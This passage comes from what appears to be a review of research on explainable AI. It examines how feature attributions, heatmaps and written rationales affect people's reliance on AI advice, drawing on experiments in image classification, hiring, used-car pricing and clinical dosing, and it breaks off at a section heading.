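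Even these figures overstate how often researchers measure decisions, because they include studies that collected only opinions. Some of the 128 papers in Suh's final group asked participants only whether they thought a method was explainable. Others compared a method with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

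Pičulin and colleagues also found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed used participants and tasks that bore little resemblance to those in real-world settings.

### The case against relying on decisions

An explanation unrelated to the model can do nearly as well as a genuine one when both are tested by their effect on users' decisions. One of the heatmaps in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment came from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph. The program had no connection to the classifier, so its heatmap could not show how the classifier chose its label. Yet people who saw it judged 72.1% of the labels for everyday objects correctly, compared with 72.6% for people who saw a genuine heatmap from the popular GradCAM method.

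People who saw the unrelated heatmap also tended to reject more labels, which helped them when the classifier was wrong, as it was for two-thirds of the test images. If a display made people reject an extra 10% of labels, chosen at random, their accuracy would rise by 3.3 percentage points in this test. With ordinary photographs, of which the classifier gets about 73% right, it would fall by 4.7 points. A misleading explanation can therefore look useful in a test where the classifier is often wrong, but do harm in practice.

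False explanations can also hide a model's faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation concealed the bias as when a truthful one revealed it. A test of users' decisions would detect this effect only if it included cases where the bias produced wrong answers.

A practical objection to comparing methods this way is the number of participants needed. According to the earlier sample-size table, detecting a difference of 0.10 in the weight of advice takes 141 people per condition. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who between them had used 16 different feature-attribution techniques. Comparing all 16 with a recommendation-only group would take about 2,400 people. Only 11.8% of those surveyed had run any user study to evaluate their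 explanations, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

Results from one task might not apply to another. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that people with heatmaps would be more accurate than the classifier alone on everyday objects, but less accurate on dog breeds, which few participants knew well. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) calls user studies indispensable for judging how informative and usable explanations are. But it warns that their findings are hard to compare and may not reflect real use, partly because researchers reuse questionable procedures.

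As a compromise, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest testing whether a computed score predicts people's performance on a particular task and, if it does, using the score to screen new methods for that task. Nguyen and colleagues ran essentially this test on the overlap scores, which failed. Another score might pass, and researchers could then focus user studies on the most promising methods.

Finally, many explanations are not meant to help anyone decide a case. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers use them to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, detect faulty mechanisms and predict failures. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents had used explanations for debugging. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses applicants' postcodes needs an accurate answer, whether or not it would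 change a loan officer's decision.

Lee and colleagues argue that explanations used this way should make claims that other researchers can reproduce and, if they are false, disprove. For example, if an explanation blames a failure on one part of a model, changing that part should remove the failure. But even a true explanation doesn't help a developer who ignores it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Adebayo and others in which people looking for faults in models relied heavily on the predicted labels and made little use of the heatmaps. Researchers could test whether explanations help developers by planting a fault in a model and counting how many developers find it.

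### Which test suits which purpose?

Each purpose makes a different claim, so it needs different evidence.

| Purpose of the explanation | Main test | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Help someone make better decisions | Decision quality with and without the explanation | Results on more than one task |
| Help someone notice the AI's errors | Decisions when the AI is right and when it is wrong, plus faithfulness | A placebo explanation |
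| Help a developer repair a model | Whether the repair that the explanation points to works | Whether developers find planted faults |
| Help an auditor check what a model uses | Faithfulness, under several tests | Whether small changes to the input alter the explanation |
| Make a system pleasant to use | Users' ratings | Whether people keep using it |

To catch a model's errors, a person has to compare the model's reasons with what she knows. Suppose the grade model predicts 8 for a pupil mainly because he lives far from school. A faithful explanation shows her the role of distance, and she may realise that the prediction is poor. An unfaithful explanation might instead show two past failures and low study time, which would give her good reason to accept a bad prediction. An unfaithful explanation could also list silly reasons for a sound prediction and lead her to reject it.

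A faithfulness test alone can't show whether she notices the strange reason or knows enough about schools to find it strange. Testing only her decisions can show that her answers improved, but not why. For example, if she catches more errors with an unfaithful explanation, she may have become more suspicious of everything, which helps only while the AI is wrong often enough.

Moshkovitz and colleagues allow an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong about similar pupils could help such a user without describing how the model reached its prediction. Researchers can judge the warning by its effect on decisions and by how often it is correct, but designers shouldn't present it as an explanation of the prediction.

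## What have comparisons of explanation methods found?

Few experiments compare two explanation methods while keeping everything else the same. Most compare an explanation with no explanation, or change the method along with the length, wording or layout of what people see. In several, explanations made people follow the AI more often. There is much less evidence that one method leads to better decisions than another.

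An early experiment showed that people may gain little even from an accurate view of how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first released in 2018 and published in 2021, people predicted apartment prices with the help of a simple model, and only some of them could see how it calculated its predictions. Those who could did not follow the predictions more closely, and they were less likely to notice the model's large errors. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they missed these errors because they focused on the model's reasoning rather than the case itself.

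### SHAP with and without a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) used weight of advice to compare three displays. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about short patient cases before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They saw some recommendations alone, some with a SHAP chart, and some with both the chart and a clinical interpretation.

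The average weight rose from about 0.50 for the recommendation alone to 0.61 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and the interpretation. These overall averages come from combining the figures for each department:

| Department | Recommendation only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Surgical | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
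| Other | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.368 |

Emergency doctors gave the advice almost twice as much weight when they saw everything, while the surgical departments showed no significant change. The other published averages imply that the four groups had 24, 20, 14 and 5 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase among the surgical staff. Seniority also seemed to matter. Faculty members gave the unexplained recommendation a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for residents, but both groups gave it 0.73 when they saw the chart and the interpretation.

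The experiment does not show whether clinical interpretations work better than SHAP, because the third display contained both. That display also gave clinicians more to read, used words as well as bars, and used terms from their work. Any of these differences could have raised the weight. It would help to test the interpretation without the chart, and a text of the same length that only states the chart's numbers. If that text worked as well as the interpretation, the medical content would not be the reason for the increase.

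Clinicians also gave the fullest display the highest average ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability. But neither these ratings nor the larger shifts show that the clinicians prescribed better.

### Content and format

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied whether people respond to what an explanation contains or to how it looks. Medical students and members of the public read about fictional patients and saw each patient's risk of gullet or stomach cancer, as estimated by a tool called QCancer. Each estimate came with an explanation produced by either SHAP or a simpler method, Occlusion-1.

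Occlusion-1 sets one fact at a time to its value for a healthy person and records how much the estimate changes. One patient in the study, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, has an estimated risk of 31.9%. The estimate would fall by 30.8 percentage points if she could swallow normally and by 28.7 points if she were 40. The six contributions on her list add up to 108 points, more than three times her estimated risk, because the effect of each fact depends on the others.

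SHAP avoids this by averaging a fact's effect over many combinations of the other facts. Suppose a healthy person has a 0.3% risk and each of two symptoms multiplies it by ten, so a patient with both has a 30% risk.

| Method | First symptom | Second symptom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | 27 points | 27 points | 54 points |
| SHAP | 14.85 points | 14.85 points | 29.7 points |

Removing either symptom would lower the risk from 30% to 3%, so Occlusion-1 gives each one 27 points. SHAP averages those 27 points with the 2.7 points that the symptom would add for someone with no other symptoms. The SHAP values add up to the difference in risk between the patient and a healthy person. Both rows are correct, but only the Occlusion-1 row shows how the patient's estimated risk would change if one symptom went away.

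Rago and colleagues showed participants a SHAP chart, an Occlusion-1 chart or an Occlusion-1 text. The two charts had the same format but different content, and the text gave the same content as the Occlusion-1 chart. Overall, participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. When the researchers took format into account, only the Occlusion-1 text did better than the SHAP chart. They conclude that a preference for text probably explains the difference.

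That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The Occlusion-1 text and the SHAP chart differ in both content and format, and nobody saw SHAP as text. The experiment found no difference between the two charts, but this does not prove that people find them equally good. It measured comprehension and trust, so it doesn't show which display would lead a doctor to refer the right patients. Still, a preference for text could explain part of the result with blood products, where only the last display put the reasons into clinical language.

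*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether the wording of an explanation affects people's decisions. The language model GPT-4o wrote neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations for each prediction about a pupil's results or a person's income. The researchers split 320 people into eight groups of 40. For each type of prediction, one group saw no explanation and three groups each saw one style. The researchers expected people to make more mistakes as the wording became more persuasive.

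None of the styles detectably changed accuracy (p = 0.44), and explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive versions also appeared to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have protected them from the most exaggerated explanations, so people who get no feedback might do worse.

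### More accurate, but no better at spotting errors

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations improved accuracy. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 online advertisements were reasonable or too high. Participants saw the photographs, the technical details and the AI's verdict from the start. GPT-5.1 produced the verdicts, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that it was right on 75% of them.

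Half of the participants saw only the overall verdict. The other half also saw the model's two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Within each half, only some participants saw written explanations. The last two columns of the table give rounded rates, some calculated from the published totals.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed the AI when it was right | Overrode the AI when it was wrong |
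|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

People with the fullest display were right about 5 percentage points more often than people who saw only the overall verdict (p = 0.011). They followed correct verdicts about 10 points more often and wrong ones about 8 points more often. This raised their accuracy because the AI was right on 75% of the advertisements. A participant who copied every verdict would have matched that rate, which was well above the average in any of the four groups.

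If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved in the same way, the groups with the least and most detailed displays would both have been right about 56% of the time. So the more detailed display made people follow the AI more often but did not help them judge when to follow it.

When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct verdicts that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong verdicts that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the separate verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

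The researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the AI was right. But participants could not have known this, and they received no feedback that would have shown it.

### Explanations that come with wrong answers

An explanation could help people notice an AI's error by showing that the AI has misread the facts. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues designed explanations to do this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk on a scale from 0 to 100. Each page showed an applicant's CV and an AI's rating, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts had affected each rating.

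The charts for the low ratings contained mistakes that a careful reader could notice. In one, the applicant's final grade counted strongly against the application and English skills also lowered the rating, even though the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

The charts had the opposite effect, as people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who did not. When the ratings were accurate, the charts made little difference. People who saw the charts also reported understanding the system better, averaging 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 for those who did not.

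Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people were convinced merely because an explanation was available. But the bars also gave specific reasons for a low rating, and the experiment had no placebo explanation to test whether people were responding to those reasons. Whether a participant saw explanations accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the inaccurate ratings. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, after the planned test did not show that explanations made errors more surprising. The paper also reports p < 0.001 for the key result, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to p = 0.007.

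In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues counted how often people changed their answers for better or worse. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars, and about half of them saw SHAP explanations of the AI's answers. The AI was right only half the time because the researchers altered some of its inputs to cause errors. On average, participants changed from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times.

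The paper argues that explanations make an AI seem more transparent, which leads people to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and therefore to follow it even when it is wrong. The evidence for the first step is good, because the researchers decided who saw explanations, and those people found the AI more transparent (p = 0.006). The later steps depend on correlations between participants' behaviour and a questionnaire they answered afterwards, so accepting the AI's answers may have led them to call it competent.

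A direct comparison of the two groups gives little support to the argument. The correlation between seeing explanations and the number of harmful changes was 0.105, too small to be statistically significant with 200 people. For helpful changes it was 0.039.

In the study by Matschak and colleagues, perceived transparency had almost the same overall association with harmful changes (0.173) as with helpful ones (0.174). They also describe a paradox, in which transparency seemed to affect harmful changes but not helpful ones. The overall associations fit a simpler account, in which people who find the AI transparent follow it more often in general.

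### When a language model argues for rejection

Some recent experiments use fluent arguments as explanations instead of charts. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reported on research in which such arguments made people more likely to follow an AI but did not improve their decisions. This appears to be the experiment that Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, since the number of evaluators and the three conditions match.

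In that experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale. According to Wright, the researchers used the decisions of an independent expert panel as the standard.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account, found that evaluators followed the AI's recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Evaluators whose mouse movements indicated deeper engagement with the AI's objections on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. A rationale may therefore help people who can check it against facts but mainly persuade those who cannot.

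The accounts differ on whether recommendations with a rationale improved decisions. Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI did better than evaluators who worked alone, and that adding a rationale increased compliance but not decision quality. The version Wright quotes says that only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. In both versions, the rationale brought no benefit beyond the recommendation itself.

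Most of the harm came from recommendations to reject. Wright reports that evaluators given a rationale were particularly likely to follow these recommendations, and so turned down more ideas that the expert panel would have advanced. The panel could have been wrong about some of them, since nobody yet knew which innovations would succeed. Wright also concludes that explanations can increase trust without increasing accuracy, but she describes an effect on how often people followed the AI, which is a measure of reliance rather than trust.

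### What do the meta-analyses show?

A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of results from many studies, which can reveal effects too small for any one study to detect. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People performed better with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI, but no better than people who saw the predictions alone. Only the second comparison tests the explanations, because the first also includes the effect of seeing the predictions.

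*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI working together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The used-car experiment fits this pattern, because even the best group fell 8 points short of the AI.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included 27 articles, three times as many as the 2022 meta-analysis. All concerned classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options. As before, people did better with explained AI than with no AI (4,589 participants). Explanations added a small gain over AI alone (7,706 participants).

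Haag also checked how carefully researchers had designed and reported each study. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit of explanations may be even smaller than the average. But those studies could also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of their tasks.

Haag sorted explanations into three kinds: feature attributions, examples of similar cases, and counterfactuals. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how much people gained.

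### What an average across tasks can hide

This result does not show that all explanations work equally well, because an average can combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. The used-car experiment makes it possible to estimate how far the AI's accuracy alone could change the result. Compared with people who saw only the overall verdict, those with the fullest display followed correct verdicts 9.6 points more often and wrong verdicts 8.4 points more often. If people responded in the same way to AIs of different quality, the effect on their accuracy would be:

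| Share of cases on which the AI is right | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | +7.8 points |
| 75% | +5.1 points |
| 50% | +0.6 points |
| 30% | −3.0 points |

A meta-analysis of four such experiments would give an average gain of 2.6 points, a figure that none of them found. It could also make one method look better than another only because researchers had tested the first with more accurate AIs.

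The best method may also depend on the task. Haag interprets the field through cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information is presented in a way that suits the problem. Photographs of similar plates might help someone judge a meal, while a list of influential facts might help someone judge a loan. If examples beat lists by 5 points in half of the studies and lost by 5 points in the other half, the average difference would be zero, even though the choice of method mattered in every study.

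Haag's three groups are also too broad to guide most practical choices. LIME bar charts, SHAP bar charts and heatmaps all belong to the same group, so comparing the groups cannot show which of these works best. Because most of the evidence comes from different studies, any difference between groups could reflect the studies' participants or tasks. Randomly assigning participants to methods within a single experiment avoids this problem, but few experiments have included several methods.

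### Is any ranking of methods justified?

The evidence does not support a general ranking of explanation methods. Results are mixed even for explanations that use examples, which several experiments have tested. Examples helped people catch the AI's errors in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but made people more likely to give up correct answers in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*.

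Comparisons of text and charts are also inconclusive. Rago and colleagues found that text was rated higher, and clinicians gave advice more weight when the chart came with an interpretation. But in the experiments with explanations written by language models, the text could increase reliance without improving decisions.

A narrower ranking can be justified. A hospital can compare two displays of the same AI's recommendations, using its own doctors and a realistic share of AI errors, to see which leads to fewer mistakes. It should record separately how often doctors follow correct recommendations and how often they override wrong ones. If a later version of the AI makes fewer errors, the hospital can use these two rates for each display to estimate whether the chosen one is still better. This is only a first estimate, because doctors may change how they use the AI once they notice the improvement.

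## How do doctors respond to AI recommendations and explanations?

Doctors in intensive care often have to choose a dose when nobody knows the best one for that patient. In sepsis, for example, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, and too much or too little of either can kill. Shafti and colleagues had decisions like this in mind when they asked for answers on a continuous scale. Researchers at Imperial College London have since studied such decisions in three papers.

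In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two drugs for patients with sepsis, based on records shown on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor reviewed 12 of 24 patients and chose the doses for the next hour. For some patients, the doctor saw only the record. For others, the screen also showed either the range of doses that doctors had given similar patients or the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, with or without an explanation.

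Each doctor saw each patient only once, so the shift is the difference between the doses chosen by doctors who had help and those chosen by doctors who saw only the same patient's record.

| What doctors saw besides the record | Fluid shift (ml/h) | p | Vasopressor shift (mcg/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
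| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's recommendations changed prescriptions, and adding an explanation made almost no difference. Nagendran and colleagues did not correct for running several tests, which makes it more likely that one of them is significant by chance. A simple correction for the six tests in the table would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Three of the four AI results would still be significant, but the vasopressor result for the unexplained recommendation would narrowly miss the threshold.

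The size of the shifts is harder to interpret because they are absolute, so chance differences between two groups of doctors add to them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), intensive care doctors who had not yet seen any advice chose fluid doses that were on average 217 ml/h away from the group's mean. If the doctors in the 2023 experiment varied as much, two groups of 20 with no help would differ by about 70 ml/h by chance, which is as large as the whole shift for other doctors' doses. Comparing two groups that both saw only the record would have shown how much of the 90 ml/h shift was ordinary variation.

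The explanation was also weak. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends the same doses to everyone in a group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. It therefore explained the patient's grouping but not the choice of doses. Some doctors commented that the measurements made no physiological sense as reasons for the doses. This explanation added little in the experiment, but a better one might have added more.

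In this experiment, recommending a lower dose than doctors usually chose made their prescriptions more similar, as hospitals often hope a recommendation will, but recommending a higher dose made them more varied. One possible reason is that doses cannot go below zero, so doctors who follow low advice end up close together, whereas high advice separates those who follow it from those who don't.

### Safe and unsafe advice at the bedside

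Festor and colleagues moved the task to a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight physicians each treated six patients. For each patient, they did an examination, prescribed both drugs, saw the AI's doses and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the AI's recommendation.

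The researchers invented all the recommendations. Of the 228 trials, 152 had safe advice and 76 had unsafe advice, defined as an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts physicians who let the recommendation stand and asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior doctor would probably have rejected it. But senior physicians in the experiment stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves, so some might still have got through.

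Physicians clearly told the two kinds of advice apart, but the weight of advice did not differ significantly between them. The published averages help explain this. In the table, the last row for each drug shows the average shift divided by the sum of that shift and the distance remaining between the physician's final dose and the AI's.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid: average shift (ml/h) | 80 | 40 |
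| Fluid: distance remaining (ml/h) | 171 | 155 |
| Fluid: share of the gap closed | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Vasopressor: average shift (mcg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Vasopressor: distance remaining (mcg/kg/min) | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Vasopressor: share of the gap closed | 0.20 | 0.21 |

These shares are rough estimates, because they assume that physicians moved towards the advice and take the remaining distances from the 19 physicians in the eye-tracking paper. They suggest that physicians closed about a fifth of the gap to the recommended vasopressor dose, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The unsafe doses were much further away, so closing the same proportion of the gap meant a shift eight times as large.

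Suppose a physician prescribes 0.10, sees an unsafe recommendation of 0.48 and changes her dose to 0.18. Her weight of advice is 0.21, the same as if she had moved about a fifth of the way towards a sensible dose. An evaluation of safety needs both this weight and her answer to the stop question, because the weight measures how far the bad advice moved her dose, which nearly doubled, while her answer shows that she thought 0.48 was dangerous and would have stopped a machine from giving it.

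The recorded shift can also overstate the danger to a patient. Physicians asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before seeing the AI's doses and in 57% after unsafe advice. The physicians most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help. In a hospital, a senior colleague might have corrected their doses before anyone gave the drug.

How closely the 83% would match practice depends on the kinds of errors an AI makes. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses, and physicians would probably miss more errors if the doses were closer to normal. In an experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

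Unsafe advice would also be much rarer than in the simulation, where it made up a third of the recommendations. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, physicians would stop about 17 of these and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe recommendation may do no harm if the physician's own dose is just as good, but if the AI prescribes better than she does, that benefit is lost.

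### Where doctors looked

Eye-tracking glasses worked well enough to record where 19 of the 38 physicians looked. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. The screen with the AI's advice drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002).

The screen also showed four explanations at once. One described in words how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. A third listed the most important measurements, and the fourth showed three past patients who had influenced the AI's training. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the increase was not significant.

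Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to rescue physicians from unsafe advice, but the experiment could not test this properly. They acknowledge that it had too few participants to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. The published intervals are compatible with both no increase and an increase of more than half. Because all four explanations appeared together, the experiment also couldn't measure the effect of any one alone.

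A more basic problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A physician who studied them carefully might have noticed that they did not fit an unsafe dose, but they contained no information about what had gone wrong. Every physician also saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group without them.

Physicians did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the physicians were not trying to work out why the AI was wrong. But the physicians had already examined the patient, and someone who has just read that the blood pressure is high can see, without looking again, that a recommendation to raise it is dangerous.

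### Explanations in other medical tasks

When a task has a known answer, researchers can check whether the shift improved the decision. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants judged 65 images without AI, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of the AI's training images.

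| | Alone | AI estimate | AI estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The AI's estimates made the clinicians much more accurate. The explanations did not significantly change their accuracy (p = 0.6) or the weight they gave the advice (p = 0.58), although confidence rose slightly. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had relied on it more. They still gave its advice considerably more weight than Yaniv's students gave each other's, perhaps because the task was unfamiliar. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and none had trained to judge age by eye.

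The small average change conceals large differences between people. After the explanations appeared, six of the ten became more accurate and four less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues describe how often five of them agreed with the AI, meaning that their estimate fell within its two-week range:

| Clinician | Agreed with the AI: estimate only | Agreed with the AI: with explanation | Change in average error |
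|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| B | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| C | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| D | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| E | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Clinician A wrote that seeing which areas the model used improved her trust and understanding, and she then followed it almost every time. Clinician E wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped checking its estimates. Clinician B improved as much as A but agreed with the AI only slightly more often. Some of B's gain may have come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations last and no group repeated the task without them.

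Nicolson and colleagues also propose a measure of appropriate reliance for numerical answers. Reliance counts as appropriate if the person moved their answer towards the AI's when the AI was closer to the truth, and kept their answer or moved it away when the AI was not. By this measure, the clinicians relied on the AI appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

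The measure can count a good decision as overreliance. Suppose a fetus is 150 days old, a clinician estimates 140 and the AI estimates 165. If the clinician then changes her estimate to 150, she is exactly right, but the change is classified as overreliance because the AI was further from the truth than her first estimate. Nicolson and colleagues state that they are judging whether the AI's accuracy justified the change, not whether the estimate improved. A researcher who wants to know whether the advice helped should also report the errors in the estimates.

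An explanation did increase the shift in an earlier experiment. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) asked 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, to estimate the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack. Each person judged two patients before and after seeing an AI's prediction, which came with an explanation for only one of the patients. The explanation marked the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and absent ones that would have changed it. The median weight of advice was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one (p = 0.002).

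The AI correctly predicted a heart attack for every patient in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the explanation would also have increased reliance on wrong predictions. The weights are also hard to compare with those from other studies because the AI gave only a yes-or-no prediction, which Panigutti and colleagues treated as an estimate of 100%. A participant could reach a weight of 1 only by becoming certain, which would be unreasonable unless the AI never made mistakes. If her initial estimate was 60% and she knew that the AI was right for 80% of patients who have heart attacks and 80% of those who don't, her estimate should rise to about 86% under Bayes' rule, a weight of 0.64.

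The contrast with the intensive care doctors may arise because the two groups received different kinds of information from the AI. An unexplained "yes" gives a nurse little reason to change her estimate, whereas a doctor can compare an exact dose with her own even without an explanation. The studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this idea.

Doctors readily follow an accurate AI when a diagnosis is either right or wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 diagnoses that clinicians made from ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. The clinicians initially disagreed with the AI on 499 and switched to its answer in 79.2% of those cases. Professors switched less often (65.8%) than senior residents (84.0%) or junior residents (79.7%). Overall, clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct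 diagnoses.

In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the switch fraction misses them.

### Doctors' ratings and doctors' decisions

Researchers often rely on clinicians' opinions to judge whether explanations work in medicine. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and diagnostic confidence, but often made the task more demanding.

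In several of the experiments above, participants' opinions did not reliably match their behaviour. Panigutti and colleagues' participants gave more weight to advice that came with an explanation, but they reported no more trust in the system that provided it, and most found the explanation unsatisfying. The nurse schedulers in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* welcomed explanations, and some said these made them more willing to act on the advice, but their acceptance of it did not change significantly.

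The 86 doctors in the 2023 prescribing experiment rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not prescribe doses closer to the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues therefore question whether researchers should use self-reports to evaluate explanations for clinical experts. In the eye-tracking paper, ratings were also unrelated to how often physicians looked at each explanation.

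Neither comparison measures usefulness directly. A doctor whose dose is close to the AI's may have chosen it without the AI's help, and the 2023 experiment did not record the dose each doctor would have given before seeing the recommendation. The time a physician spends looking at an explanation also doesn't show how much they used it, because a paragraph about past patients takes longer to read than a bar chart.

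Sonographers who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their errors more when they saw them (r = −0.74 between rated helpfulness and the change in error, p = 0.014). With only ten sonographers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to −0.21, so the true correlation could be weak. Nicolson and colleagues also tested many other possible predictors, which makes a chance finding more likely.

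The two results need not conflict, because one study compared the ratings with accuracy and the other compared them with how closely doctors followed the AI. An explanation can be useful by showing a doctor that the AI's advice is wrong, in which case her decision improves without moving closer to the recommendation. Ratings could then be related to accuracy, as they were among the sonographers, but not to how closely doctors follow the AI. Nagendran and colleagues could not check this because nobody knew the correct doses.

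One way around that difficulty is to use a panel of experts as the standard. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* counted a clinician's insulin dose as agreeing with the panel if it changed in the same direction and differed by no more than 20%. This makes errors measurable, but an AI that found a better dose than the experts did would receive a lower score.

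### Accepting part of a recommendation

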